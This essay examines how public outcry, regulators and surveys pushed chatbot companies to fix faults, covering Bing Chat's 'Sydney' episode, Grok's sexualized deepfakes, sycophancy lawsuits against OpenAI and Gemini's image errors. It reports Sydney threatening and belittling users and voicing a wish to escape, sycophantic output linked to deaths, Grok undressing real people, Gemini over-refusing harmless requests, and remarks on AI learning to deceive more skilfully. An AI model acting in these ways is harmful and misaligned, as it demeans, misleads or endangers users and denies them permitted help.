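Even a backlash that leads to a poor repair might do some good by alerting people to a danger before something worse happens. The essay *Bing's threats are a warning shot* treats Microsoft's chatbot as such a warning. In *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours wrote that the episode revealed only a little about how careful large companies would be, and that Bing Chat was neither very dangerous nor an example of the most worrying kind of misaligned AI.

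Those two readings illustrate a problem that a commenter raised in the discussion of Hubinger's post. Whether an event is a warning shot is a matter of interpretation. By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who already doubts the danger can call the event a minor bug and patch it. The commenter pointed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but provoked a much larger reaction than several more serious accidents. The example also helps the other side by showing that people sometimes act on a failure that has killed no one, but it gives no reason to expect the size of the reaction to match the size of the danger.

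The AI researcher Andrew Ng was more confident that people would get a useful warning. The same discussion recounts that during a game of hide-and-seek, Ng heard his five-year-old daughter whispering to her three-year-old brother, persuading him to lie about where she was hiding. Ng argued that most abilities develop slowly, so if AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, people will notice early and have plenty of time to stop it. This assumes that early attempts at deception will be clumsy, which seems likely, and that developers will respond by finding out why the model tried. If they only penalize the attempts they catch, the model may learn to deceive more skillfully.

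## The view that rules, regulators and representative samples should judge

An outcry can alert a company to a fault even if it isn't a good test of what counts as one. People who would rather rely on written rules, the law or a fair sample of the public therefore treat backlash only as a reason to investigate.

With written rules, a developer knows in advance what its chatbot must not do and can test for it before release, whereas a developer that relies on public reaction has to guess what people will mind. Rules also make it easier to treat similar cases the same way. Protest led Meta to withdraw its Galactica demo, but ChatGPT stayed available even though it also produced plausible falsehoods. A rule about such falsehoods might have allowed both or neither, but whoever applied it would have had to explain any difference in treatment.

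Legal procedures such as Ofcom's also give the accused company a right of reply. Screenshots can mislead because a user can invent a chatbot's answer or leave out the instructions that produced it. When users posted Bing Chat's threats, nobody was responsible for checking the posts.

The last reason is that online backlash leaves out people who don't post. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of users like a change to a chatbot and 10 percent dislike it. If 2 percent of the dissatisfied users complain online and 0.1 percent of the satisfied ones post praise, about 69 percent of the posts will be hostile. A company that relies on the posts will wrongly conclude that most users dislike the change. A random sample avoids this error by giving each user the same chance of being selected, however loud or famous they are.

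### Asking a sample of the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might disagree about the best answer.

Participants saw four answers to each prompt. GPT-4o wrote one, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions about how to respond. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. They also scored the answers against criteria that OpenAI had prepared, and wrote criteria of their own.

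OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec's guidelines. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

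The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's discussion of pairwise preferences suggests that it measures how often the model and a participant preferred the same one of two answers. If so, choosing at random would score 50 percent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training included data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the guidelines. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's tastes.

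OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the guidelines and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could notice things the automated method missed, such as that participants would value a chatbot recognizing indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read everything with many more participants.

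OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the study led OpenAI to update its guidelines on political content. OpenAI's reviewers also considered dangers that the participants' rankings could not reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. That was reasonable, since a person who approves of one persuasive political message hasn't approved of sending a different one to each of a million voters. But OpenAI kept the final decision for itself and never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

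Anthropic made an earlier attempt, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the principles that won broad support. Anthropic's participants judged general rules, while OpenAI's judged particular answers. People can easily agree with a rule such as "be honest" without knowing what it requires in a hard case. Preferences about particular answers are more concrete, but somebody still has to work out the rule behind them.

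Neither study gave everyone an equal say. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate to within about 3 percentage points what share of a population holds an opinion, but OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, and the company acknowledges that its criteria biased the selection. Even a perfect sample can produce an unfair standard if most people enjoy a feature that badly harms a few. Advocates of formal standards usually turn to the law to deal with such harm, because it can protect people who have never used the chatbot.

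### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025 and early January 2026, Grok undressed people in photographs when users of X asked it to. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualized images of women and children in a matter of days, according to LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at no fewer than 23,000.

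X first held its users responsible. At the start of January, its safety account warned of consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). On January 5, Ofcom contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. Grok was still producing sexualized deepfakes on January 7 (Jaruszewski, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, 2026).

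xAI then limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, so that anonymous users could not abuse the tool. This probably reduced the number of images, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia followed the next day. On January 12, Ofcom opened its formal investigation into X.

On January 14, X announced two further restrictions, which Kapoor quotes. It had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It was also *geoblocking* the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, refusing such requests only from users "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

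In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's own website, according to a Wired investigation summarized in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of those images could have predated the restrictions, but guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

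Neither Britain nor the European Union has yet reached a verdict. In February and March, Ofcom ran a behavioral audit of X and Grok, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, and Ofcom promises a further update by the end of the year.

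The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the EU's case on January 26. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission is examining whether X did this before adding Grok's functions. Vergnolle, writing on December 3, treated the outcome as undecided.

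The DSA had given X the advance notice that advocates of written rules want. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk. One of them called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to fall under X's duty, though X may have thought otherwise. The rule did not prevent the scandal because nobody made X include Grok in its reports.

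### Outcry or the threat of penalties

The effect of public anger is hard to separate from that of possible fines, partly because the anger prompted regulators to act. Ofcom opened its investigation in response to widespread reports of the images. Without the outcry, it might not have acted in January.

The timing suggests that legal pressure influenced X's response. While X faced mainly criticism, it blamed users and then put the tool behind a paywall. It introduced the broader restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its case, on the same day that California's attorney general announced another. X also had reason to take European regulators seriously. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for transparency failures, the first fine under the DSA, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026).

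The geoblock is stronger evidence than the timing. People in countries where such images are legal may be just as disgusted by them, so a company responding only to disgust would have little reason to vary the rule by country. However, the restriction on editing that X announced had no geographical limit, and wider public anger may help explain that.

Other companies have acted without this kind of threat. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update within days, although no regulator had opened an investigation into it. But OpenAI could easily return to an earlier model, while X was restricting a feature it sold. Penalties probably matter most when a company benefits from the conduct people object to.

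A regulator can get a fault fixed without a public outcry, as happened in a smaller part of the Ofcom case. While examining X's evidence, Ofcom found that accounts that had not proved their users' age could, under certain conditions, still see pornography that X had meant to hide from them. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Few users would have noticed it, and a teenager who did would have had little reason to complain. X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

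### A complaint becomes a legal demand

State officials also took up the flattery that annoyed ChatGPT's users in April 2025. On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot output. They linked such output to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old, and to hospitalizations for psychosis (Attorneys General, 2025). They also rejected companies' use of their residents as "guinea pigs" for experiments, which comes close to rejecting iterative deployment.

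In their letter, the attorneys general cited OpenAI's published explanation of what went wrong with the GPT-4o update to argue that giving too much weight to thumbs feedback can make a model more sycophantic. The explanation had helped outsiders understand the fault, but because it also helped officials build a case, other companies may conclude that it is safer to explain less.

The attorneys general warned that the companies might be breaking laws on defective products, unfair or deceptive practices, warnings about risks, and children's privacy. They asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026, to 16 changes, including testing for sycophancy before release, procedures for recalling a dangerous chatbot, independent audits, and published statistics on complaints. The companies would also notify users who might have received a harmful sycophantic answer. This would help people who would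 not otherwise know they had something to complain about.

Joint letters of this kind have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out, but they put a warning on record that may help in a later lawsuit. New York's attorney general then subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, on behalf of a 42-state coalition, demanding records on subjects that included sycophancy and the treatment of minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but doesn't establish wrongdoing. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

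Florida sued OpenAI the same month, and eight more states followed on October 14. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists Florida and five of the eight among the signers of the December letter. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and talk to it for longer, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

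These suits rest on consumer protection law that long predates chatbots. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that they came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That settlement gives other companies a reason to reduce flattery even if their users enjoy it, which a user outcry would not have done.

### Rules that lag behind conduct

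Legislators, like testers, have trouble foreseeing what people will do with a chatbot. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services where users encounter one another's content. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the internet and can't produce pornography falls outside it. The regulator, Ofcom (2026), explained in February that it could investigate how Grok's images spread on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Creating such images of adults, or asking for them, did not become a crime in Britain until February 6, weeks after the scandal.

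The European Union took longer to act. Its ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, began to apply on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). By then Grok's users had been making such images for about a year. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law and would rather regulators vigorously enforced the ones they had.

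Enforcement is also slow. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block a site, but even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom suggests a new power to make companies act while an urgent investigation continues. This would bring enforcement closer to the speed of a public outcry, but companies would have less chance to reply before they had to comply.

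Law can also depend on complaints as much as public backlash does. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who appeared in deepfake pornography or whose names the sites linked to it. Only eight appeared in manipulated images still online, while the others turned up in places such as pages promoting nudification tools or leftover search results. Shultz and colleagues argue that EU rules fail these women because the rules apply only after the harm, rely on victims to find and report the images, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, though most of the harm occurs on small sites.

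Broader rules can cover new conduct, but they give developers less notice of what is required. The EU ban covers systems sold without "reasonable safety measures" against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). That phrase can apply to techniques not yet invented, but a developer can't be sure in advance which measures will satisfy it. The attorneys general went much further, defining "delusional" output as anything false or likely to mislead, including output that makes a chatbot seem human. Giving the wrong date for a battle would meet that definition. If officials can't realistically act against every such answer, they will have to choose which ones to pursue, and public anger may well influence their choice.

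### Imagined cases and interested officials

Surveys avoid some of this delay, but they ask people about situations they aren't in. OpenAI wrote the prompts for its study, and participants judged each answer in isolation. Someone might approve of a chatbot writing erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on it. Flattery is especially hard to judge this way, because a stranger can see that one answer is too kind but can't tell what months of such answers would do to a lonely person. OpenAI suggests giving participants more context and time to deliberate. Asking people again after they had used the chatbot for several weeks would probably help more, but it would expose them to the behavior they were judging.

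Whoever runs the process may also have something to gain from the result. OpenAI chose the prompts, the ranking model and the changes it would accept. Attorneys general have political interests too. When Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, announced the December letter, he also promised to defend states' right to regulate AI in the absence of federal rules. The letter's signatories came from both parties, but seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October were Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Vergnolle reports that the US administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the DSA. The administration has also issued an order against "woke AI".

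An official's motives don't determine whether a chatbot harmed anyone, and the states will have to prove their allegations in court. Politics can still affect which companies officials pursue and which cases they drop. Courts can reject weak cases, but they can't consider cases that officials don't bring.

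## Did outcry discover the fault or force action on it? Bing Chat, 2022 to 2023

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Microsoft had used that code name since late 2020 for chat features it was testing in India, and it later confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to Bing Chat. Bing Chat's threats didn't make headlines until February 2023. If Microsoft already knew about the fault by then, it learned little from the outcry, which mainly forced it to act.

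### A complaint on a support forum

According to Mollman, Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you", and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Gupta then mentioned sharing screenshots, and it answered, "You are either delusional or paranoid." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply from the thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior."

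On December 5, another user posted an argument in which the chatbot denied that Elon Musk owned Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation, according to Futurism. Another wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The support agent who answered questions on the forum wrote, "I'm not quite sure I understand your post", and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

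Mollman could not confirm that the posted replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them, but they closely resemble what many people saw in February.

On February 19, 2023, while Bing Chat was in the news, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's thread, and the AI expert Gary Marcus then wrote about it. Matsakis reports that Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

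He may have been sincere. In a tweet quoted in the discussion of *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, he said the team had been focusing on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). People looking for false answers and security holes can easily overlook vicious behavior in a chatbot.

However, The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* reported that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies, including some that users had posted on the forum in November. Either some people at Microsoft knew what Parakhin didn't, or the company was describing its general tuning as a response to complaints it had overlooked. Users on the forum saw no fix, and the chatbot was still hostile when it reached a wider public.

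### From the launch to the front page

Microsoft introduced Bing Chat on February 7 as a limited preview. The user Marvin von Hagen tweeted the chatbot's hidden rules. The chatbot, which could search the web, found out and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to the newsletter post *AI #1*. It also said "You have not been a good user" to a person who had asked about showings of *Avatar*.

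Microsoft first addressed the problem on the evening of February 15, in a post about its first week of testing. The mostly cheerful post promised better answers about live sports scores and financial reports, and said that long sessions could lead to replies outside "our designed tone". One reader of Hubinger's post called this "mindbogglingly insane" because Microsoft barely acknowledged what everyone was talking about.

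Kevin Roose's column appeared the next morning, and The New York Times put the story on its front page. The chatbot had told Roose that it loved him, that its real name was Sydney, and that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterward. He had thought that factual errors were the biggest problem with such models, but he now worried that they would learn to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech*, 2023).

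Microsoft's technology chief defended testing the chatbot in public, and within days the company limited each conversation to five user messages and their replies.

### How 71 percent of users could approve

Microsoft's February 15 post, *The new Bing & Edge*, also reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up. A GeekWire reporter who used Bing every day found this broadly consistent with his experience. He worried that stories about the chatbot's outbursts, including his own, gave too much weight to unusual cases and too little to a real advance in search.

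He had a point about how most people used the product. Parakhin said that most conversations lasted only one to three turns, while Microsoft was tracing the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people rate an answer and 710 of them like it. If 10 of the 1,000 had instead been in long, hostile sessions and all 10 had clicked thumbs-down, approval would have fallen from 71 percent to about 70.3 percent, too small a change for anyone to notice.

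Microsoft therefore could not have found a rare fault from the ratings, however serious it was, unless somebody had looked at long sessions separately. Even then, the ratings might have been misleading, since some people enjoy provoking a chatbot and might rate an outburst highly. The 71 percent figure is good evidence that most people liked Bing's answers, but it has almost no bearing on whether a chatbot should tell people that nobody will care about them.

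### Why the chatbot turned hostile

Microsoft's two reasons were that the model could become confused in a very long session about which question it was answering, and that it tended to reflect the tone of the person writing to it.

Both follow from how a language model predicts the next text. If the conversation has become an argument, more argument is a likely continuation. Parakhin added that the labels marking who had said what were not working properly in long conversations. After enough rude or strange messages, the model could confuse the speakers and predict the user's next message instead of replying. If the user was angry, that predicted message might be angry too.

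This explains why long sessions would be worse, and why starting a new conversation would help. Microsoft also put some of the blame on users, writing that the tone problem "requires a lot of prompting". Some users disagreed. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, one person reported that Bing Chat became suspicious after an innocent question about ASCII art (pictures made from typed characters), though they had had only about four conversations with it. Another had used it for about a week, mostly for searches and friendly conversation, and recalled only one defensive exchange.

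A third participant thought many people would also have become defensive if spoken to the way users spoke to Bing Chat. But another argued that the same prompts wouldn't have provoked anything similar from ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, so users were setting off a tendency already in the model. If that is right, provocation explains when the hostility appeared but not why Bing Chat was so prone to it. The comparison with other chatbots rests on users' experience, though, not on a controlled test.

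Outsiders proposed several explanations for the tendency itself:

- **Hidden instructions.** Users extracted what looked like Bing Chat's system prompt, including instructions to resist manipulation, which might have made it treat ordinary questions as attacks. Parakhin said the leaked versions left out the sample exchanges in the real prompt, and participants disagreed about how much of the leaked text the model had invented.
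- **A badly chosen character.** Microsoft may have deliberately trained the chatbot to have a livelier personality than ChatGPT and misjudged the result. This was a guess.
- **Missing training.** Microsoft may have left out reinforcement learning from human ratings.
- **Search results about itself.** Bing Chat could read recent posts about Sydney's outbursts and continue in the same style.

The commenter who proposed the missing-training explanation later called it confirmed, but that overstated the evidence. Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the model needed more training. Neither shows that Microsoft skipped reinforcement learning, and a later New Yorker article, based largely on Microsoft's side of the story, said the model had gone through it.

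If Bing Chat picked up its manner partly from posts about it that turned up in searches, the outcry was making the fault worse while exposing it. That may have happened in February, but it can't explain Gupta's conversation in November, because hardly anyone had written about Sydney by then.

### What the companies knew before the launch

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the board's procedures date to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Later reports suggest that Microsoft had tried GPT-4 on users in India before that review.

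Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made this allegation in June 2024 in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. He said he had been told that Microsoft began the tests in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

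Two later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who wrote that Altman had not told OpenAI's board of directors about Microsoft's unapproved tests of GPT-4 in India. In 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not consider the model very dangerous but was concerned about the precedent, because she wanted companies to follow their safety procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful.

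The tests probably began without approval. Shaw's denial is hard to reconcile with sworn testimony and Hagey's reporting. However, Kokotajlo and Campbell both came from OpenAI and may have heard the same story there. A later review of GPT-4 wouldn't contradict their accounts.

It is less clear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Microsoft described the Sydney tests as "based on earlier models", and Parakhin said the chatbot had changed gradually from one of Microsoft's models to one of OpenAI's. If Gupta's version ran on a Microsoft model, two different models behaved in much the same way, and something they shared, such as sample conversations or instructions, may have been the cause. If it ran on early GPT-4, Microsoft had more than two months' notice of how nearly the same system treated people.

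Kokotajlo also said the safety board had learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop a wider release. If he was correctly informed, complaints had reached people whose job was to assess such risks before the wider release. But he was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft disputed his account.

OpenAI had also advised Microsoft against rushing the unreleased model into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft went ahead even though OpenAI said it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

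OpenAI had predicted that the chatbot could behave bizarrely, users had reported it, and someone at Microsoft was apparently already trying to fix it, so the public didn't discover the problem. But the February preview probably taught the company something about when it happened. Parakhin wrote that his team had only recently discovered how the model drifted in long conversations, and had initially missed that users could confuse the model about who was speaking.

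Microsoft's own tests were poorly suited to finding this. Sarah Bird, who led its responsible AI engineering team, said at the launch that the company had the new model play a hostile user in thousands of practice conversations with Bing and then graded the results. Her example was a user seeking help to plan a school attack. Such a test can show whether a chatbot helps criminals but may not show how it treats someone who compares it to another robot. Parakhin conceded that the simulated users were less creative than real ones and "very nice by default".

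### What the repairs could and could not change

The first repair capped conversations at five turns a session and 50 a day, but didn't change the model. Each new session started without the earlier messages, so the cap limited how much of an argument could be in the model's input when it replied. This should have worked well against hostility that built up gradually, but it couldn't prevent a hostile reply in the first five turns. It also ended long conversations that were going well.

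Parakhin called the cap "Not the best way - just the fastest." Microsoft soon raised it to six turns a session and 60 a day. A user could still have ten full-length conversations a day, so the change mainly added one turn to each. Parakhin said longer sessions would require a second model to detect when a user had changed the subject, and Microsoft didn't have enough computing capacity to run it for everyone without making people wait longer for access.

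Microsoft also made Bing Chat end certain conversations. When users asked it about its feelings or about Sydney, it now replied with some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." A company can produce such refusals with further training, new instructions or a separate program that intercepts the question. Whichever method Microsoft used, the refusals kept users from seeing disturbing answers but didn't show that the model would no longer produce them. They also made this harder for outsiders to check, because the blocked subjects were the ones most likely to reveal whether the model could still behave as Sydney.

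A later update introduced three tones, called Precise, Balanced and Creative. Precise gave shorter answers closer to search results, while Creative gave longer and more descriptive ones. Parakhin had found it very hard to make the chatbot both imaginative and reliably factual, so the company let users choose. He said the tones used different prompts and "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Unlike the cap, this fix could affect the chatbot's tendency to turn hostile, because retraining changes the model's weights. But the tones addressed users' tastes more than their safety, and a chatbot could be hostile in all three.

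The same update improved behavior that had "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial". The six-turn limit was already in force, so if Microsoft was still finding adversarial replies, long sessions were only part of the problem, as the user who asked about ASCII art had found. Microsoft was also loosening replies that had become too restricted, which meant correcting some of its earlier fixes.

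None of these changes could remove the thousands of words of Sydney's conversations and people's reactions to them from the web, where developers get text to train new models. About a year and a half later, a commenter on Hubinger's post wrote that people had reported characters like Sydney in Claude 3 Opus and in Microsoft Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, and suggested that both models might have learned the character from those transcripts. The reports are anecdotal, and chatbots can become hostile for other reasons.

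### The users who wanted Sydney back

Some people liked the behavior that the repairs removed. One reader of Hubinger's post wrote that the examples made Bing "sound fun to talk with" and joined the waiting list. In August 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was still posting "FREE SYDNEY".

Parakhin ran a poll on Twitter to try to measure demand for longer conversations. He asked whether to keep the limits at five turns per conversation and 50 per day, raise them to six and 60, or raise them further. Of the 64 people who voted, 94 percent wanted more than six and 60, and nobody wanted to keep the existing limits. He admitted that the sample was small but considered the result clear.

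The poll reached people who followed a Bing executive, and probably few of those the chatbot had frightened. Its question was also only about conversation length, so someone who wanted 20 turns to plan a holiday would have voted the same way as someone who missed Sydney's declarations of love. The result suggests that the cap annoyed enthusiasts, but it doesn't show how many users wanted Sydney back.

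Still, Sydney had admirers, so the public had not clearly judged its conduct unacceptable. Gupta had not asked to be insulted, but someone who joined the waiting list after reading the transcripts knew what to expect. Microsoft could have offered an openly eccentric chatbot to adults who asked for one and kept it out of search. That would not have addressed Roose's worry, because a chatbot can still influence people who choose it for entertainment.

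### Why February brought action and November did not

A support agent who didn't recognize the product replied to Gupta's complaint. Roose, a columnist at one of the world's best-known newspapers, heard from Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Microsoft introduced a cap within days. Roose's prominence may explain the difference, but the contrast alone doesn't establish that.

The best objection is that much more had changed than who was complaining. By mid-February, Microsoft had testers around the world, and many were publishing similar conversations. One strange transcript on a support forum might be a hoax or a fluke, but dozens from unconnected people are hard to dismiss. Microsoft acknowledged the problem the night before Roose's column appeared, which supports this objection. It may have known the column was coming, because journalists usually ask companies for comment first,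 but other complaints were already public.

However, the February 15 post proposed only that Microsoft "may need to add a tool" for restarting a conversation, and it assured readers that most of them wouldn't encounter the problem. After the front-page story, Microsoft imposed a limit on everyone, so the column probably affected how drastic the fix was, though more screenshots also appeared during those days.

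Microsoft also had more at stake by February. Sydney had been a little-known trial in November, but Bing Chat was now the company's challenge to Google. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". A single embarrassing conversation could now damage a major launch, no matter who published it.

Gupta's complaint may also have gone to the wrong place. The agent's question suggests that nobody had told the support staff about the trial. If so, a thousand complaints might have achieved little more than one. That would be less sinister than indifference to users in India, but it doesn't excuse Microsoft much. The company chose to test an unfinished chatbot on people there, and it owed them a way to report problems to someone who would understand them.

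On this evidence, the number of complaints probably got Microsoft to admit the problem, and prominent coverage probably got it to act quickly. Status mattered at least in deciding who received a serious answer. Whether it also decided when the repair came is something that Microsoft's records could settle:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The support ticket for Gupta's complaint | Whether anyone passed it to the Bing team, and what they did |
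| Counts of complaints and long sessions in India and Indonesia | Whether hostility was rarer there, or just as common and less noticed |
| Dated notes on changes to the model since November | Whether Microsoft was already working on the fault that users had reported |
| Internal messages from February 7 until the cap | Whether the company had decided on a cap before it knew of Roose's column |
| The safety board's minutes | Whether reports from India reached it before the wider release |

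The number of hostile sessions and complaints in India would matter most. If long sessions there turned hostile as often as those in February, and several users had complained, it would be hard to argue that Microsoft lacked evidence. If Gupta's conversation was one of very few, waiting for more reports would look more reasonable. The public has little information because the forum has since disappeared and, as Willison notes, only an archived copy of the thread remains.

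## Can a divided public set one standard? Gemini's images and Grok's politics

Most people who read Bing Chat's threats agreed that a search engine shouldn't make them, even if some found them entertaining. A year later, the people protesting Gemini's images wanted different things from Google, and in 2025 xAI heard complaints about Grok from both the American left and right. Because their critics disagreed with each other, neither company could satisfy them just by removing whatever offended someone.

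### Three weeks of pictures

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot, formerly called Bard, the ability to draw people. Morris reports that on February 21, social media users began pointing out that it drew the US Founding Fathers as people of color. Other posts showed a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024).

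Users also had trouble getting Gemini to depict white people. A former Google engineer wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get it to acknowledge that they exist, and others made a game of trying. One user reported that asking for more historical accuracy had made the pictures less accurate. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist". On Thursday morning, about a day after the protest began, Google said it would pause generating images of people.

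On Friday, Raghavan blamed two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, without accounting for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but wouldn't promise that Gemini would never again produce offensive pictures.

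By then people were also complaining about Gemini's text answers, including one that equated Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. The following Tuesday, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, printed the memo in full. Pichai promised updated product guidelines, better launch procedures, and more evaluations and red teaming. These measures went further than Microsoft's cap on conversation length, because they could catch other faults before release. But Pichai didn't specify in the memo what range of people Gemini should draw.

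Google expected to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. In late August 2024, the company began letting users generate images of people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers.

### How a few added words can change history

In *prompt rewriting*, a program edits a user's request before passing it to an image model. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which rewrote requests to OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 to make the pictures more diverse. A user who asked for a typical American would get people of several races.

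Suppose a program adds "from diverse racial groups" to every request for a picture of people before sending it to an image model. If a user types "Draw the signers of the Declaration of Independence", the added phrase contradicts the history, since all 56 signers were white, but the model will often follow it. The same phrase does no harm when someone asks for a person walking a dog. The program's mistake is not checking whether the request already determines who should appear. If the user asks for a more accurate picture of the signers, the program may add the phrase again.

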